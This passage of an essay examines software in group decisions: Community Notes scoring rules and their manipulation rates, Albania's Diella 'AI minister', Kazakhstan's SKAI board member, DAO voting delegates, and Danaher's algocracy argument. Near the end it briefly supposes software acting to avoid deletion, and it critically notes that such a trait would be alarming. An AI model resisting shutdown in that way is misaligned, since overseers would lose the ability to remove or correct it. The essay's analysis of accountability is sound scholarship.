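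The same thing happens on X at a much larger scale. Laprevotte designed another rule for Community Notes that shows a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already shown. Applied to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule selected 35,945 that X had not shown and left out 22,596 that X had shown. Among ratings from people to whom X had shown the notes at random, 85.8% were "helpful" for the notes the rule added and 86.5% for those it left out, so neither set was clearly better.

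The rules also differ in how they can be abused. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's rule. Adding the new rule to X's system cut this to 5.6%, but it raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts working together could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. Ratings alone cannot settle which rule to use, because a platform that worries most about censorship might prefer the new rule, while one that worries about propaganda might keep the old one.

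Training data can have a similar effect. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from British participants, and its predictions may be worse for people who express themselves differently. X trains the Community Writer on notes that raters previously found helpful, so it learns a style that has already succeeded under the current formula. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The review also cites Volpe, who objects to making consensus the target and reads Habermas as not arguing that discussion should be designed to end in consensus.

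People steer groups too. A chair decides who speaks, when the discussion ends and what goes into the minutes. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a chair who wants A can have the group vote on B against C first. B wins that vote, then loses to A. To get C instead, the chair would start with A against B. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule avoids every such problem, so removing the software would only change who has this power.

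Software can also be easier to check than a human chair. X publishes the formula's code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reports running the code and getting the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Laprevotte could also try a different rule on the same data, whereas a past committee meeting can't be rerun with a different chair.

This reply is convincing for Community Notes' formula and for Polis, but less so for language models. Anyone with the data can calculate why note A failed. The Habermas Machine's ranking depends on a model with billions of parameters, and reading its code would not explain why it predicts that a participant will dislike a draft. An outsider could still test it, for example by rewriting one person's opinion in less polished English and checking whether the winning statement changes. X has published the Community Writer's prompts and code, but the prompts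 do not show what its custom model learned in training.

People may also be able to inspect a rule without being able to change it. A committee can vote to replace its chair, but X's contributors can only study the formula and suggest improvements, and the company decides whether to adopt them. In November 2025 the company added a second scoring model that can show notes with fewer ratings. This was a sensible response to complaints about slowness, but contributors had no vote on it.

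An organiser who wants to limit this power could choose the rule before seeing any votes and publish the results under several others. In the traffic example, residents would learn that their real disagreement is about how much weight the smaller group should have, and could discuss it openly. If the same statement won under every rule, the choice would hardly matter. But in Laprevotte's comparison, 58,541 notes passed only one of the two rules, X's or the alternative, while 69,074 passed both.

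## Should software hold a vote or an office?

Community Notes and the Habermas Machine help groups reach a result, but neither has a seat in the group. Software could take one of three roles in a decision-making body. An *adviser* makes recommendations that the people in office can ignore. A *delegate* casts a vote that belongs to one person, who gives it instructions and can take the vote back. A *member* has its own vote. Public announcements do not always match the legal role, as with Albania's "AI minister".

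### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's online services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

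The President's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the President instead made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that the President stopped short of calling it a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) gives Diella's title as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", but the title alone does not give Diella a minister's powers.

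The constitution, which the Constitute Project publishes in English, requires ministers to swear an oath before the President, and a cabinet act is valid only if the prime minister and the proposing minister sign it. Article 103 limits the office of minister to people who could be members of parliament, and only adult citizens can stand for election. That makes it a better basis for requiring ministers to be natural persons than Article 100, which DW cites but which covers how the cabinet works. Diella can therefore neither sign a cabinet act nor vote on one, and is legally at most an adviser for which Rama is responsible.

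On 18 September 2025, Rama had a video shown in parliament in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members protested and walked out. The government's programme passed with 82 of 140 votes (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

A month later DW found no evidence that Diella made real decisions, and the government had disclosed nothing about its training data, code or human supervision. In August 2026 the details of how Diella would oversee tenders were still incomplete, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a plan for ministries to buy through a central purchasing operator. VloraNews' *Rama zgjeron “ekipin” virtual/ Pas Diellës, së shpejti shfaqet edhe Gjoni* describes Diella as involved in procurement by then, which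 could mean anything from answering bidders' questions to ranking their bids. Both that article and Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) report that a second avatar, "Gjoni", will soon join Diella.

AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under investigation for corruption. In December 2025 its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest on suspicion of manipulating tenders (Tirana Times, 2025). Prosecutors have since charged both, but had indicted nobody by August 2026, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government in February 2026. She had agreed to lend her face and voice to a digital assistant, but not to a minister, and asked the court to suspend Diella in that role (Tirana Times, *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026). The government rejects her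 claims.

AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, argues that an AI minister could make corruption easier. Officials who collude with a bidder risk being caught, but someone who altered an opaque system's code or training data could favour the same bidder without leaving a trace. This is a good objection to a secret system, but a weaker one to a system that publishes its criteria and records every score, because that record would be harder to hide than the cash in wine boxes that prosecutors describe in the AKSHI case. The government promises that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But Rama has also called Diella, half jokingly, a daughter who is "very loyal to her father", and a system meant to keep politics out of tenders should not be loyal to the prime minister.

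### A seat on a Kazakh board

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its largest state companies, went further, at least formally, in October 2025, when it introduced a neural network called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, it runs on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM and attended its first meeting when the board reviewed nine months of results.

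A 2026 draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, describes SKAI as an additional member that the state, sole shareholder of the Samruk-Kazyna fund, appointed "on a pilot basis". When the fund announced SKAI, Kazakhstan's general company law reserved board seats for natural persons, although the fund also has its own statute. The company law requires the meeting's chair and the board's secretary to sign the minutes, so SKAI does not need to sign them.

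Even a full vote might give software less influence than it sounds. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people besides SKAI. If everyone votes and each vote counts equally, SKAI can turn a 4–3 majority into a 4–4 tie but cannot create a majority. With six people besides SKAI, as in the draft listing document, it could break a 3–3 tie.

The word "independent" is harder to justify. Independent directors normally have no close ties to the company, so they can question its managers. SKAI learns from the fund's own archive, and whoever maintains SKAI can change how it votes. If the managers control the maintenance, they can change how one of their own supervisors votes.

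### Delegates in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens, usually one vote per token. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, count the votes and can carry out the result. Many token holders don't have time to read the proposals, so they delegate their votes to someone who does.

That delegate can be software. Governatooorr, which developers of the Autonolas project released in 2023, uses a language model to read proposals and vote with the tokens that holders have delegated to it. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports another blockchain, described plans for "digital twins" that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly. The developers choose the model and write its basic instructions, while the holder decides whether to delegate. The software signs its votes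 with a cryptographic key, and the program that counts them does not check whether a person or a machine used the key.

Courts may still hold people responsible for votes cast by software. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, which had not defended itself, to pay a penalty of $643,542 for running an illegal trading platform. The American regulator that brought the case treated the DAO as an association of the token holders who had voted. On that theory, someone who lets software vote for them might share responsibility for a decision they never read.

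Some human candidates have promised to rely on software if elected, which would leave a person holding the office and taking the blame. Kayser-Bril recounts that Andrew Gray, who planned to use Polis to guide his votes in the British parliament, won 99 of about 36,000 votes in 2023. Victor Miller, who campaigned with an AI to become mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, received 327 of 11,500 a year later.

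### Why the law asks for a person

Company laws often reserve board seats for human beings. Delaware requires every director to be human, and Germany requires the same of every member of a management board, while Britain accepts companies as directors if at least one director is human. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty, and a court can order them to pay damages or ban them from running companies. These rules work because they give directors something to lose. Constitutions do much the same for ministers through oaths, signatures and criminal liability.

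Lawmakers could change these rules, since they have already given companies legal personality. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) to register as an "algorithmically managed" company if its software can be changed. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no members. Critics doubt that courts would accept such a company. Even if they did, the legal capacity to sign a contract would not show that software should govern anyone.

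### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher's objection to rule by software concerns legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a decision's authority. His argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if they come from procedures that people can understand and take part in.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes public decisions harder to understand and leaves people less room to take part.
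3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's discussion of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best, with algorithms in place of the experts. Estlund argues that even if some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at identifying them, it doesn't follow that those people should rule. He says authority has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably refuse to obey someone whose only claim to authority is being cleverer.

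The first premise is too strong if it requires every citizen to understand every procedure, since few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. A more plausible version requires that some people outside the government understand a procedure well enough to challenge it, and that citizens can remove those who chose it. Simple benefit rules with published tests could meet this standard. Diella did not meet it in October 2025, because outsiders did not know what data it used or who supervised it.

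The second premise combines secrecy with complexity. A government can end secrecy by publishing documents, and doing so would have revealed much of what outsiders did not know about Diella. Complexity is harder to address, because publishing a language model's code would not explain why it chose one bid over another, just as publishing the Habermas Machine's code would not explain its rankings.

Danaher considers two responses and doubts that either will succeed. *Resistance* means keeping algorithms out of public decisions, which would give up their benefits and be hard to enforce now that institutions depend on them. *Accommodation* means using algorithms while protecting people's role, for example through human review, improvements to people's reasoning, tools that let citizens watch the authorities, or partnerships between individuals and software. But reviewers may not understand what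 they review, and citizens gain little if they need one opaque program to understand another.

The evidence on human oversight supports part of this pessimism, since human reviewers often fail to improve on the software. The Colorado child protection trial is evidence against it. Resistance there, by keeping the score from social workers, would have meant more children in hospital with injuries. Accommodation seems to have worked because the teams still made the decisions. But a trial of one score used by small teams is weak evidence about software that drafts a law.

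### Do better results justify authority?

*Instrumentalists* reject Danaher's first premise. They hold that a procedure deserves authority if it produces better results than the alternatives, and the philosopher Richard Arneson defends democracy on this basis. If software awarded contracts with less corruption than officials did, an instrumentalist would not prefer the officials just because they are human.

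This is persuasive where people agree on what a better result is. Nearly everyone wants fewer bribes, and a government could compare tenders run with and without the software and have an outside body check the results. It is much less persuasive where people disagree about the aim. Suppose a town can build a road for €8 million that lasts ten years or one for €12 million that lasts twenty. The second costs €0.6 million per year instead of €0.8 million, but the first leaves €4 million for a school now. Software can calculate these costs, but it cannot show that parents are wrong to want the school.

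An instrumentalist could reply that the town should vote on its aims and let software pursue them. That works for a narrow task such as checking whether a bid is complete. But broader aims conflict in ways voters did not foresee, so someone has to interpret what the voters wanted. If software does the interpreting, it is making policy again. Estlund's reply to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", also applies here.

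A defender of elections also has to explain why the losers should accept a bad result. One reason is that they had an equal say and can try again at the next election. A software minister could deliver better roads, but people who disagreed with its decisions would not have this reason to accept them unless voters could replace the minister.

### Copies and equal votes

One person, one vote works partly because it is hard to produce new people quickly. If an assembly splits 60 to 40, adding 21 copies of a program to the losing side reverses the result, 61 to 60. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply much faster than human beings. They also take seriously the possibility that such minds would have interests. Even if digital minds did have interests that it seemed unfair to ignore, giving each copy an equal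 vote would let whoever owned the most computers decide elections.

An organisation could stop copies of a program from gaining extra votes by giving one vote to each model or owner, however many copies run. It would then have to decide when two versions of a model differ enough to count separately, and a developer could exploit that rule. Software that votes as a person's delegate avoids the problem because the vote still belongs to the person. Token voting also resists copying, since a thousand programs that share one token have one vote between them, but it gives rich holders more votes than poor ones.

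A subtler weakness of delegates is that they can all make the same mistake. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. By a result of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, the majority is then right about 98% of the time. If all 101 use delegates that run on the same model and give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the votes reflect a single opinion. Different instructions would make the delegates less alike, and on questions of taste there may be no wrong answer. But if all of a DAO's members use one popular delegate, a large majority is not strong evidence that they are right.

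### Removing and punishing software

Voters can remove a minister and a court can imprison one, but neither threat deters software. The threat of deletion would deter a program only if it acted to avoid being deleted, which would be an alarming trait in software that held office. Giving software an office would therefore widen the responsibility gap.

Three replies are common. Switching software off or retraining it may prevent the next mistake faster than an election would. The law fines companies even though they, like software, cannot go to prison. And a human can answer for the software, as Rama does for Diella.

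The comparison with companies is the weakest reply, because a fine works on the people who own or manage the company and want to keep its money. Switching software off corrects an error, but the political issue is who controls the switch. Albania's parliament can remove Rama only by electing another prime minister with the votes of at least 71 of its 140 members, and Rama's party has 83 seats. Voters who dislike only Diella have no separate way to remove it.

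Naming a responsible human is the best of the replies, but it undermines the case for giving software its own vote. If a person has to understand each vote and answer for it, that person might as well cast it, with the software as an adviser. Samruk-Kazyna's directors, for example, could read SKAI's analysis without counting its vote.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together*, a November 2026 experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, tested AI agents in four simulated settings where users shared resources. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. This is a reason for caution about personal delegates, even though they look more democratic than a single software official because each person keeps a vote and chooses how to use it.

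Loyal agents could produce such a result. In an invented example, ten farmers share a well. An extra hour of pumping earns one farmer €10 but does €15 of damage, which all ten share equally. That farmer gains €10 and loses only €1.50, so an agent working for that farmer pumps. If all ten agents do the same, each farmer gains €10 but loses €15. An agent working for all ten would not pump for the extra hour.

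The finding does not imply that one agent should govern everyone, because a simulation can measure how a group fares by a chosen standard but not whether real people would accept the agent or agree with that standard. A single agent also concentrates power in whoever configures it, which is the main worry about Diella. In the example, an agent for all ten farmers could maximise their total income by giving most of the water to the farmer with the best land.

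It also doesn't show that delegates would vote badly. The ten agents do harm because each acts separately. If they could vote on a binding limit, all ten would support it, since each farmer is €5 better off when nobody pumps. Delegates would face the same problem if they voted on grants from a shared treasury, as members of many DAOs do, because each could trade its support for a payment to its own user. A DAO could limit this by capping total grants before the delegates vote, and by requiring the holders themselves to approve any change to the cap.
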